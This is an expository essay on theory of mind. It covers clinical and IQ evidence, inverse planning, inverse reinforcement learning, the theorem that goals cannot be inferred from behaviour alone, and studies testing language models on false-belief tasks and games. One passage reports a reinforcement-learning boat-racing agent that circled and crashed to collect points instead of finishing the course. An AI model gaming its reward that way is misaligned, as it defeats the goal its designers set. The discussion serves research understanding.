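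Psychopathic people may also use their cognitive empathy less readily. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain areas involved in the offenders' own experience of touch and pain responded less than in other men, but the difference shrank when the researchers asked everyone to empathise. Lindsay Drayton and colleagues (2018) used the picture of a room in which a figure sees only some of the dots. The figure's view slowed psychopathic prisoners less than other prisoners. Heyes's team found the usual delay when an arrow replaced the figure, so Drayton's result could reflect a difference in attention instead. Either way, psychopathy separates knowing from caring within social life and provides little evidence about skill with machines.

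The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia gives clearer evidence about that. It destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, and patients become tactless, impulsive and indifferent to their families. Memory and spatial skill often survive well in the early years, so a man may still find his way across town after he has stopped noticing that his wife is upset.

Carol Gregory and colleagues (2002) compared 19 patients with frontotemporal dementia to 12 with Alzheimer's disease, which typically affects memory first. The frontotemporal patients did badly on every theory-of-mind test, including simple false belief and the eyes test. The Alzheimer's patients had trouble only with questions about what one person thinks another thinks, which put a heavy load on working memory.

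Frontotemporal dementia usually damages executive function too, which could explain some of the failures. But in 2001 Sinclair Lough and colleagues described a patient, J.M., who did reasonably well on executive tests and extremely poorly on theory of mind. The disease can therefore take away cognitive and affective empathy together while leaving much nonsocial ability intact. However, it damages so much tissue that researchers cannot tell from it whether one mechanism or several have failed.

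### Do people with high IQs read minds better?

If the two skills were wholly separate in healthy people, theory-of-mind scores would be unrelated to IQ. Baker and colleagues checked this in 2014 by pooling studies of more than 3,500 people who had taken both an intelligence test and the eyes test. The average correlation was 0.24, which means the two scores had about 6 percent of their variation in common (0.24 squared). Verbal and nonverbal intelligence correlated with the eyes score about equally.

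In 2018, Thomas Coyle and colleagues used several theory-of-mind tests and estimated *g* from the ACT, an American college entrance exam. They found that *g* predicted only a limited part of the variation in theory-of-mind scores. Students vary less in academic ability than the whole population, which tends to make such correlations smaller.

Unreliable tests make correlations smaller too. A score that changes with a person's mood or luck in guessing cannot closely track anything else about her. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. Suppose the eyes test had a reliability of 0.6 and the IQ test 0.9. The corrected correlation would be 0.24 / √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.33, and the shared variation would rise from 6 to 11 percent.

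The correction assumes that the eyes test is a noisy measure of theory of mind. *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. It reviewed 273 studies and found 75 different tests, only about a third of which were designed to measure differences between individual adults. Of the tests with usable data, about half were so easy that average scores came close to the maximum. Such a test cannot distinguish a good mind-reader from an excellent one, so it would correlate poorly with IQ even if mind-reading depended heavily on intelligence.

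The tests also agree poorly with one another. Yeung and colleagues found 93 reported correlations between different tests, and counted a correlation as meaningful if it reached 0.19, a low threshold. About a third fell short, even though the reviewers used the highest figure whenever a study gave several. Correcting for unreliability among the eight most popular tests made little difference. The eyes test barely correlates with Strange Stories, another test of the same supposed ability, and may have more in common with IQ.

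A weak link with IQ therefore doesn't show that social skill is independent of intelligence. There may be several social skills, some more dependent on intelligence than others. Scores on Mitko's physics tasks correlate well enough to suggest a single ability, but nobody has yet assembled a set of social tests that does so as convincingly.

### Is there a trade-off?

Baron-Cohen's empathising-systemising theory describes two drives. Empathising is the drive to identify what others think and feel and to respond with a fitting emotion. Systemising is the drive to analyse or build systems that follow rules, such as engines, timetables or proofs. Baron-Cohen thinks autistic people tend to be strong systemisers who have difficulty empathising, and that the same genes may contribute to both traits.

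In 1999 Baron-Cohen and colleagues described a mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist, all with Asperger syndrome. The mathematician had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. All three scored poorly on the eyes test, very well on a test of everyday physics, and normally on a puzzle that requires planning. These cases show that a person can have outstanding technical ability and still do poorly on a social test. But he chose the men because they were unusual, so their results can't show that strength in one ability weakens the other.

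In 2018, David Greenberg, Baron-Cohen and colleagues published a much larger study, which analysed short questionnaires from more than 600,000 people, of whom about 36,000 said they were autistic. On average, women rated themselves higher on empathising and men higher on systemising. Autistic people and people who worked in science and engineering leaned further towards systemising. The gap between a person's two scores accounted for 43 percent of the variation in autistic traits, far more than sex or age did.

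These findings all rest on self-report. People's ratings of their own empathy may reflect what they think is expected of a man, a woman or an engineer, and Yeung and colleagues excluded such questionnaires because they barely correlate with performance on tests. The 43 percent is also partly a result of overlapping questions, since the questionnaire on autistic traits includes questions about reading faces and collecting facts, much like those in the other two. The gap between two scores also doesn't show that one rises as the other falls. Sally Wheelwright and colleagues (2006) found only a weak negative correlation between empathising and systemising among Cambridge students.

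A trade-off between the two skills may also appear among scientists when the general population has none. Suppose a laboratory hires anyone who is either brilliant with equipment or very good with people. It turns away everyone with neither strength, so many of its staff will have only one. A visitor might conclude that there is a trade-off between the skills, even if they were unrelated among the applicants.

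In 2013 Anthony Jack and colleagues found that thinking about people reduced activity in brain areas used for mechanical problems, and vice versa. This suggests that it is hard to do both at once, but it doesn't show that people who are good at one are bad at the other. The eyes test's positive correlation with nonverbal IQ is mild evidence against such a trade-off.

### Separate in adults, connected in childhood

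Skill with people and skill with machines can be separate in humans, most clearly in dementia and in some very able autistic people. They also overlap, since people who score well on intelligence tests tend to do slightly better on social ones. Two skills can share some abilities and still each depend on others, just as running and swimming both benefit from a strong heart, but a runner with an injured shoulder may be unable to swim.

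These cases are a poor guide to which minds are possible, because they all come from one species. A patient who can still mend an engine after losing interest in people learned about engines while his social abilities were intact, so his case doesn't show that he could have learned without them. On Herrmann's account, children acquire technical skills largely through social learning, and a child who grew up outside any culture would acquire few of the ones that set humans apart.

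Even if skill with people and skill with machines always occurred together in humans, that would not show that they must occur together in every mind. They might be linked in humans because they depend on the same genes or lie in neighbouring brain tissue. A system that acquired its technical knowledge in another way would not have to share those constraints, though it might have others.

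## Can goals be worked out from behaviour alone?

Whether people understand each other through a special module or general intelligence, they have to infer what someone wants from what that person does. Psychologists have described a procedure for this that is exact enough to run on a computer, and engineers use nearly the same procedure to infer what a machine's user wants. It works well when people act sensibly. But an observer who assumes nothing about how sensibly a person acts could watch her for a lifetime, predict everything she does, and still not know what she wants.

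### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning means inferring goals from actions by asking which goals would have made those actions sensible. Ordinary planning runs from a goal to an action, as when someone who wants coffee walks towards a café. An observer who knows how people plan can run this backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

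The left side is the probability that a person has a certain goal, given what she did. P(goal), the prior, is how likely that goal seemed before she acted. P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to act that way. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

To fill in P(action | goal), the observer needs a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that they tend to choose the better option but sometimes slip:

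P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how well the action serves the goal, and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost never picking the worse action when β is high.

Suppose a walker is on a path that leads left to a café and right to a library. A step towards the place she wants has value 1, a step away from it has value 0, and β is 2. If she wants coffee, the left step has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and the right step has a weight of exp(0), or 1, so she goes left with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. If she wants the library, she goes left with probability 0.12. An observer who initially thinks the two goals equally likely will give coffee a probability of 0.88 after one left step and 0.98 after two.

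### How closely people follow the formula

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared calculations of this kind with people's judgements. Sixteen people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. The film paused at various points, and people rated how likely each goal was.

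In some mazes, the wall had a gap. When the dot went around the wall, people thought B was less likely to be its goal if there was a gap than if the wall was solid, even though the dot took the same path. A dot heading for B would have used the gap. People were evidently comparing what the dot did with what it could have done, as the formula requires.

The model's predictions correlated best with people's average ratings, at 0.97, when it allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally. The correlation was 0.82 when the model assumed that the dot kept one goal throughout. But a crude rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. In this experiment, the correlation was 0.95 for the best model and 0.91 for the crude rule.

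The crude rule did so well because most of the films had an obvious answer. It failed when the dot's latest move fit A and B equally well. People who had seen the dot ignore the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but under the rule the two were about equally likely.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to beliefs. In one of the study's films, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the film.

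The model reaches this conclusion by looking for the combination of beliefs and desires that would make the whole walk sensible. The table shows how well it and three simpler models matched people's ratings across 73 films.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
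| Direction of movement alone | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The last model matched the full one on beliefs, but only after the researchers had fitted ten separate weights to people's answers. In a second experiment, people used someone's path to work out where three hidden food carts stood. The last model scored only 0.61 with 48 fitted weights, against 0.91 for the full model.

These figures are impressive, but they measure agreement between a model and people, not whether either is right. The cartoon student has no real taste in lunch, so the answers can't be checked against it. The team also made 78 films but left five out of the analysis because the student's path did not fit the assumption that he was acting rationally. The results therefore offer little evidence about how people interpret someone who acts irrationally.

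The ratings also don't show where the procedure comes from, since an inherited module or a learned skill could produce the same ones. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people reuse the machinery they plan their own actions with, which is close to Goldman's idea of simulation. Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the assumption that people seek rewards and avoid costs as a long-standing principle in research on intuitive psychology, but they say its origins are an open question.

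### The engineers' version

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to collect as much reward as possible. Its designers have to supply a reward function, a formal statement of the system's goal, and they often get it wrong. In one boat-racing game, a system that was supposed to finish the course learned to go round in circles, crashing as it went, because this scored more points.

In inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, a system observes a person and infers which reward function would explain her behaviour, so nobody has to write the function by hand. Once it has inferred her goal, the system can find its own way to achieve it in a new setting, where copying her actions would give it little guidance. Copying would also reproduce her mistakes. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), researchers showed in 2007 that a system can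 outperform the person it learned from.

Engineers have mostly settled on a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of the action's value. Psychologists use the same rule, and researchers in both fields call people who follow it "noisily rational".

Real mistakes often repeat, but the rule treats them as random slips that cancel out over time. Suppose the walker wants to spend her mornings in the library finishing an essay, but the smell of coffee draws her left every time. After ten left turns, the formula with β = 2 gives odds of about 485 million to one that coffee is her goal. One could argue that she does want coffee, since she keeps going there. But the formula was meant to determine whether the café is her goal or her weakness, and assuming that mistakes are random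 already decides that question.

### A walker who acts against her goal

Now suppose the observer allows that the walker might have a β of −2, meaning that she usually does the opposite of what would serve her. Such a walker goes left with probability 0.12 if she wants coffee and 0.88 if she wants the library. The observer considers four kinds of walker and initially treats them as equally likely.

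| What she wants | How she acts | Chance of a left step | Probability before | Probability after one left step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | For her goal | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Library | For her goal | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Coffee | Against her goal | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Library | Against her goal | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

The two rows for coffee add up to 0.5, as they did at the start. They would still add up to 0.5 after a thousand left steps, because a sensible coffee drinker and a perverse library user are equally likely to take each step.

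Considering perverse walkers does not make the observer's predictions any worse. After one left step, he expects another with a probability of 0.79, and so does an observer who never considered such walkers. Their forecasts will stay identical for as long as they watch, even though the second observer is nearly certain that she wants coffee and the first has no idea whether she does.

Most people would think a sensible walker more likely than a perverse one. If the observer starts by giving perversity a probability of 1 percent, a long run of left steps raises the probability that the walker wants coffee to 99 percent, but no higher, because the steps never change the odds of 99 to 1 between the sensible coffee drinker and the perverse library user. Those odds come from the observer's initial assumption, and watching the walker can't supply or correct them.

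Adding a third destination would not let the observer identify the goal either. If the path also led to a park, someone who perversely avoided the library would visit the park as often as the café, so the observer could rule her out. But he could not rule out a woman who dislikes coffee (a value of −1) and acts against her own dislikes (a factor of −2). Since −2 × −1 equals 2 × 1, she behaves exactly like the coffee lover however many places there are to go.

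### The general result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to such examples. They divide a person into two parts. One is her reward function, R. The other is her planner, p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and blunders. Together they produce her policy, π, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

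p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the policy π perfectly, so he has nothing left to learn by watching. He still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, which is like trying to work out two numbers from their sum.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one such planner simply produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Any goal is therefore compatible with everything a person does. Suppose a woman likes coffee and always turns left to get it. The table shows four ways to split her behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

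| Reward function | Planner | What it means for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Everything has value 0 | Produces her actual behaviour regardless of reward | She wants nothing and goes left anyway |
| Whatever she does at each moment has value 1, and anything else 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | She wants to do precisely what she does |
| Whatever she does at each moment has value −1, and anything else 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | She hates everything she does and always does what she hates |
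| Her real reward function with every sign reversed | Her real planner, aiming for the reverse | She dislikes coffee and acts against her dislikes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate, because they fit the behaviour without explaining it.

Engineers already knew that behaviour leaves some less serious doubts about a person's goals. Doubling every value in a reward function does not change the best course of action, but this is harmless because it does not change the order of the person's preferences either. Other doubts disappear once the observer has watched a perfectly rational person in enough different surroundings. Doubt about whether the person is rational remains, and it can be harmful. Without an assumption about the planner, whatever a helper does for the walker, she might have a goal that makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

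### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Scientists often have several explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The perverse walker looks like a contrived explanation that this preference should rule out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A planner and a reward function together must produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come very close to that minimum because each consists of the policy plus a few short instructions. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes hardly any extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

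A realistic account of a person needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To separate what people want from this bias, an observer would have to know how strong it is, why it affects chocolate more than wine, and which people are most prone to it. All this lengthens the program, so a preference for short programs favours the degenerate accounts over the true one.

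Armstrong and Mindermann prove, for any reasonable programming language, that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that reversed goals are about as simple as real ones. The last step of their argument, that the realistic account is markedly more complex, is weaker because it is only a conjecture. They support it by pointing to the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple formula for human rationality. They also consider other measures of simplicity, such as one that penalises slow programs, and argue that these don't remove the problem.

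The theorem applies to a learner that prefers short explanations and knows nothing about people except how they behave. Engineers can build in more assumptions, and the dispute is over which ones to use and where to get them.

### Learning how people go wrong

A system could try to learn people's biases for itself. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) replaced the fixed rule for how people choose with a neural network that learned to plan as the demonstrator did. Learning the planner could lead to better guesses about the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the harm from using it in place of an exact one far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well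 as data.

The theorem still applies to their method. In an early version, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the learned planner started out noisily rational and then adapted to fit the person's behaviour. It could therefore infer that a person was somewhat biased, but its starting point steered it away from inferring that a person was wholly perverse.

Someone's bias can even help an observer who knows about it to work out her preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

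*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong. It shows that a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. If the walker's real β is 4 and the system assumes 2, it will infer that coffee is worth 2 to her instead of 1, but still correctly infer that she prefers it. If she is slightly mistaken about her own task, the learned reward function is roughly as good a guide to the task as she is.

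This is reassuring about small errors in β, but not about getting its sign wrong. If the walker's β is −2 and the system assumes 2, the scaling factor is −1, and the system will mistake what she wants for what she wants to avoid. The result also depends on people making some mistakes. The system can infer how much more the walker values coffee if she goes left 88 percent of the time, but if she always goes left, it can infer only that she values coffee more.

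The way people act also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on modelling human error treated it as fixed. A newcomer to the town may turn left because she doesn't yet know where the library is. A system that takes her for an experienced resident will wrongly infer that she wants coffee. The paper studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning, and assumes less about them than noisy rationality does.

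### Asking people, or looking inside them

The observer could ask the walker whether she wants coffee, but can learn from her answer only by assuming that people usually mean what they say. If she walks perversely but answers honestly, her answer reveals a goal that her walking could not. But speech is also behaviour, so it is part of her policy, and a woman who says "coffee" and walks left might be perverse in both.

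Most people would accept that assumption, and it seems safer than assuming that they usually act in their own interest, but it still needs qualifications. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions in a survey affects how people describe their values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles after hearing an argument for the other side. If a person's account of herself depends on who asks and in what order, the observer has to decide which version to believe.

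What happens in a person's head is also evidence of their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but he is playing with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands. Two opposite goals could explain this. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he does hold them.

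An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see what her choice alone does not show, namely whether she had relied on the odds or on Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But the observer would have to know which activity in her brain represented "probability of winning", and that activity is not labelled. In practice, people would judge Alice by how she behaves on other evenings, which relies on the assumptions about human nature that the theorem shows they need.

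### Writing down what people assume

People judge one another's goals all the time, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and suggest that researchers look for the smallest set sufficient to infer goals from behaviour.

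One way to make such assumptions explicit is to build them into a programming language. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a theory of mind is like a language made for one kind of task. Their example is memo, which began as a tool for cognitive scientists. It has words such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses" instead of the general vocabulary of most programming languages. A programmer can combine these words to describe any number of people, including what one thinks another is thinking.

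Suppose Ali goes to a bar after work and prefers good bars close to his office. In memo, he chooses each bar with a probability proportional to exp(quality − distance), the same rule as the walker's. Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he will go. She has to model how he chooses and pick the bar where she is most likely to meet him.

If the programmer forgets this and makes Zoe go wherever Ali is, memo rejects the program, because Zoe would have to be clairvoyant. A more general language for reasoning about probabilities runs the equivalent program without an error and calculates that they are almost certain to meet. Chandra and colleagues argue that memo contains a theory of mind because it excludes programs like this one.

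The proposal also offers an answer to Fodor's difficulty that almost any fact can matter when people interpret one another. In the food-truck model, the code for beliefs and desires is mixed with code for walls and walking distances, so it is hard to say which part is the theory of mind. In memo, the programmer describes the walls in an ordinary programming language and passes that description to memo. The program that runs memo contains rules for belief and choice but nothing about walls or trucks. Similarly, a database language can find the cheapest flats near a station without any built-in knowledge of flats.

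In this respect memo resembles the looser kind of module that Barrett and Kurzban describe. But a human programmer selects the facts memo receives, and a mind would need another way to select them.

Memo rules out clairvoyance, but it does not determine what Ali wants. If the programmer writes exp(distance − quality) instead, Ali prefers bad bars far from work, and the formula is still valid. The language specifies how beliefs, goals and choices fit together, but the knowledge that people rarely want to walk a long way to a bad bar has to come from outside it.

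### Must the assumptions be innate?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that people do not learn their shared assumptions from observation. But a child has information beyond other people's behaviour, so it does not follow that the genome must supply these assumptions or that the theorem supports an innate module.

A child has wants of her own and knows about them without having to watch herself. If she assumes that other people resemble her, as Goldman's account suggests, she can rule out most of the strange goals that would fit their behaviour. She also hears people explain one another. A father who says "Grandma's looking for her glasses" tells his daughter the goal behind the behaviour she sees. She has to trust that he usually says what he thinks, but from that one assumption she could learn many others, much as Heyes proposes. Under the theorem, she must start with something she did not learn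 from behaviour, but it could be as little as a readiness to believe her parents and to treat others as like herself, which is far less than a built-in theory of mind.

A machine could learn in a similar way from text. Novels, letters and news reports often contain sentences such as "she turned left because she wanted a coffee", and almost never explain a visit to a café by a hatred of coffee. A system that learned to predict such sentences well would have to learn which goals people attribute to which actions, including the assumptions behind those attributions. This is consistent with the theorem, because the data include human judgements about goals as well as the behaviour.

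The system can learn from the text that people would say "she wants coffee", but the text doesn't establish that she does want coffee. The system's designers can bridge that gap by deciding to accept the usual human judgement as the answer. That decision is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it can be stated briefly, and the system can learn nearly everything else.

The verdicts are sometimes wrong, and they sometimes conflict. People are often blind to their own biases, and what they write about themselves will reflect that. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A system trained on both would have learned two sets of assumptions and would still need a basis for choosing between them.

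## Can a general learner pick up social understanding from data?

A child could learn why people act as they do partly from hearing people explain each other's behavior, and a machine could learn it from text. Large language models are a test of the second idea. Developers first train these neural networks to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. In pretraining, the network receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A training program adjusts the network's connections to make the piece that actually came next more probable. The same network learns recipes, computer code and love letters this way, and no engineer sets part of it aside for understanding beliefs or desires.

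If a network trained on human writing can work out where Sally will look for her marble, then a general learner can acquire that ability from data, and an innate module is not the only possible source of it. Children might still acquire it differently, because the network's data already contain people's explanations of one another. The people who wrote them may have an innate module for understanding minds, and the network could learn to reproduce what that module produces without having one itself.

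The comparison is still useful because a language model is in nearly the opposite position to the older Nicaraguan signers. It has been trained on vast amounts of language about mental states but has never lived among people.

### The first tests

In a study first released in 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave false-belief stories to 11 language models. Some stories had the same plot as Sally's, and in others a character found a bag with a misleading label, such as popcorn marked "chocolate". Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that models could not have memorised them. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models by itself or the tests did not measure it.

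Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. The earlier model GPT-3.5 still often answered that she believed it held chocolate. Its success on the original story had evidently not depended on working out what she could see.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, hints and irony, but was worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by mistake. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published tests. GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on a set of tests that another team wrote from scratch.

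Ullman's changes also tested more than theory of mind. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues (2025) traced many of the errors to a lack of knowledge about the physical world. The models made far fewer mistakes when Pi and colleagues stated explicitly that someone can see through a transparent bag. The Sally-Anne task also tests more than theory of mind in children.

### What a right answer measures

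*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) attributes much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. A model might have one if its answers match people's or, more strictly, only if it also reaches them by the same kind of computation. For example, looking up 7 × 8 in a table gives the same answer as multiplying, so the two methods are equivalent in the first sense but not the second. The favourable studies mostly show matching answers, while the critical ones use altered stories to probe the computation, so both can be right.

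Their other example is a robot that touches its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows it recognises itself by touching a mark it can see only in its reflection. The robot does not recognise itself, but its success doesn't make the test worthless for chimpanzees. Similarly, the Sally-Anne task could be a fair test of children but a poor one of language models.

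Some of the tests for models are easy to pass in the robot's way. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) checked eight popular collections of theory-of-mind questions and found that simple rules did well on four of them. One collection, Hi-ToM, asks questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan, the first person named, left the room. This rule gets 95 percent of all the questions right, and 99 percent of the most deeply nested ones.

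The researchers also trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on one of the flawed collections. Its score rose from 62 to about 95 percent on that collection but fell from 44 to about 34 percent on Hi-ToM. The model had learned quirks of the training questions that led it to wrong answers on Hi-ToM.

Shortcuts were most common for questions about beliefs, the kind researchers have relied on most, and rarer for questions about intentions. A program can often answer a belief question without understanding anyone, by keeping a list of who was in the room when something moved, but there is no such list for why someone moved it.

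### Does training in reasoning help?

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and programming, so that steps leading to correct answers become more likely. If understanding people is general reasoning applied to people, this training should also help models answer questions about Sally.

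de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave classic tests to several of these models, including Anthropic's Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. They also wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's alterations. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. The last column covers four questions in which a character could simply see the object, because it was in a transparent container or lay on top of something, and the column before it covers the other ten.

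| Model | Sally-Anne | What one person thinks another thinks | Altered stories | Altered stories with the object in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0 |

In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the experimenters asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability.

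The failures in the last column are harder to interpret. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu should see the flower in its new place when he comes back. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve such stories by picturing the room. But they report no human scores for these stories, and some people might also say that Adu would go to the chest first.

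Claude's answer fits a wider pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from reworded Sally-type stories, including some in which the character watches the object move and so has a true belief. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100 percent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 38.5 percent on the false-belief questions and 80.5 percent on the true-belief ones. On a test with only false-belief stories, o1-preview would have received full marks, even though it often attributed false beliefs to characters whose beliefs were true.

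Goals were harder for the models than beliefs. In another set of questions, about someone moving around a home, o1-preview correctly answered 96 percent of the belief questions and 51 percent of the goal questions. No model in the comparison got more than about 60 percent on goals. Models that track people's beliefs well may thus be much worse at recognising their goals.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models had no consistent advantage on theory-of-mind tasks. Reasoning for longer sometimes made their answers worse, and models often matched the wording of the answer options instead of working out the answer. The paper concludes that skill in mathematics and programming does not carry over to social reasoning.

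Zhong and colleagues used the same kind of training but rewarded correct answers about minds. Their 7-billion-parameter model first scored 46 percent on a set of questions without obvious shortcuts. Training it to give the right answers directly raised the score to 83 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 89 percent when the model wrote out its reasoning, but only to 79 percent when it didn't. So step-by-step reasoning helps with questions about people, but a model seems to need practice on such questions to use it well. This fits the view that social understanding is a learned skill better than the view that it comes automatically with general intelligence.

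### Playing against someone

A model that answers questions about a story only observes the characters, and critics made the same complaint about the Sally-Anne task. Winning a game or persuading someone requires using a guess about another mind. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 67 people and several models play 150 rounds of a game as an employee who can work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapted to the employee's expectations, could inspect or not. The employee gained by working when the employer inspected and shirking when it did not.

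| Player | Average payoff per round | Rounds spent working |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting the employer first | 0.56 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 1% |
| DeepSeek, predicting the employer first | 0.50 | 40% |

GPT-5 did about as well as people without any special prompt. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time unless the researchers first prompted them to predict the employer's choice. DeepSeek earned more with this prompt, probably because its own choices became harder to predict. Its predictions were no better than chance, so the gain isn't good evidence that the prompt brought out a hidden ability to read opponents.

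In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, 184 people and the models played against programs ranging from one that did not reason about its opponent to one that reasoned about what its opponent expected it to do. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated. GPT-5 did better, and beat the human average against every program.

However, people had only three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 had no time limit and received a written record of past rounds, so its advantage may come from memory and time. Sohail and colleagues also looked for the strategy that best explained each player's choices. In the employee game, the same strategy fitted both people and GPT-5 best, and it took into account how a player's own moves influence the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, different strategies fitted people and GPT-5. GPT-5 can match or beat people at these games, but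 the choices do not establish that it uses the same computation.

Cooperation can demand just as much. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two copies of a model each take on a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a cook and the other a surgeon, and the words are "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "knife" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the cook knows the other's job, and both know this, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of recipes. If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either job.

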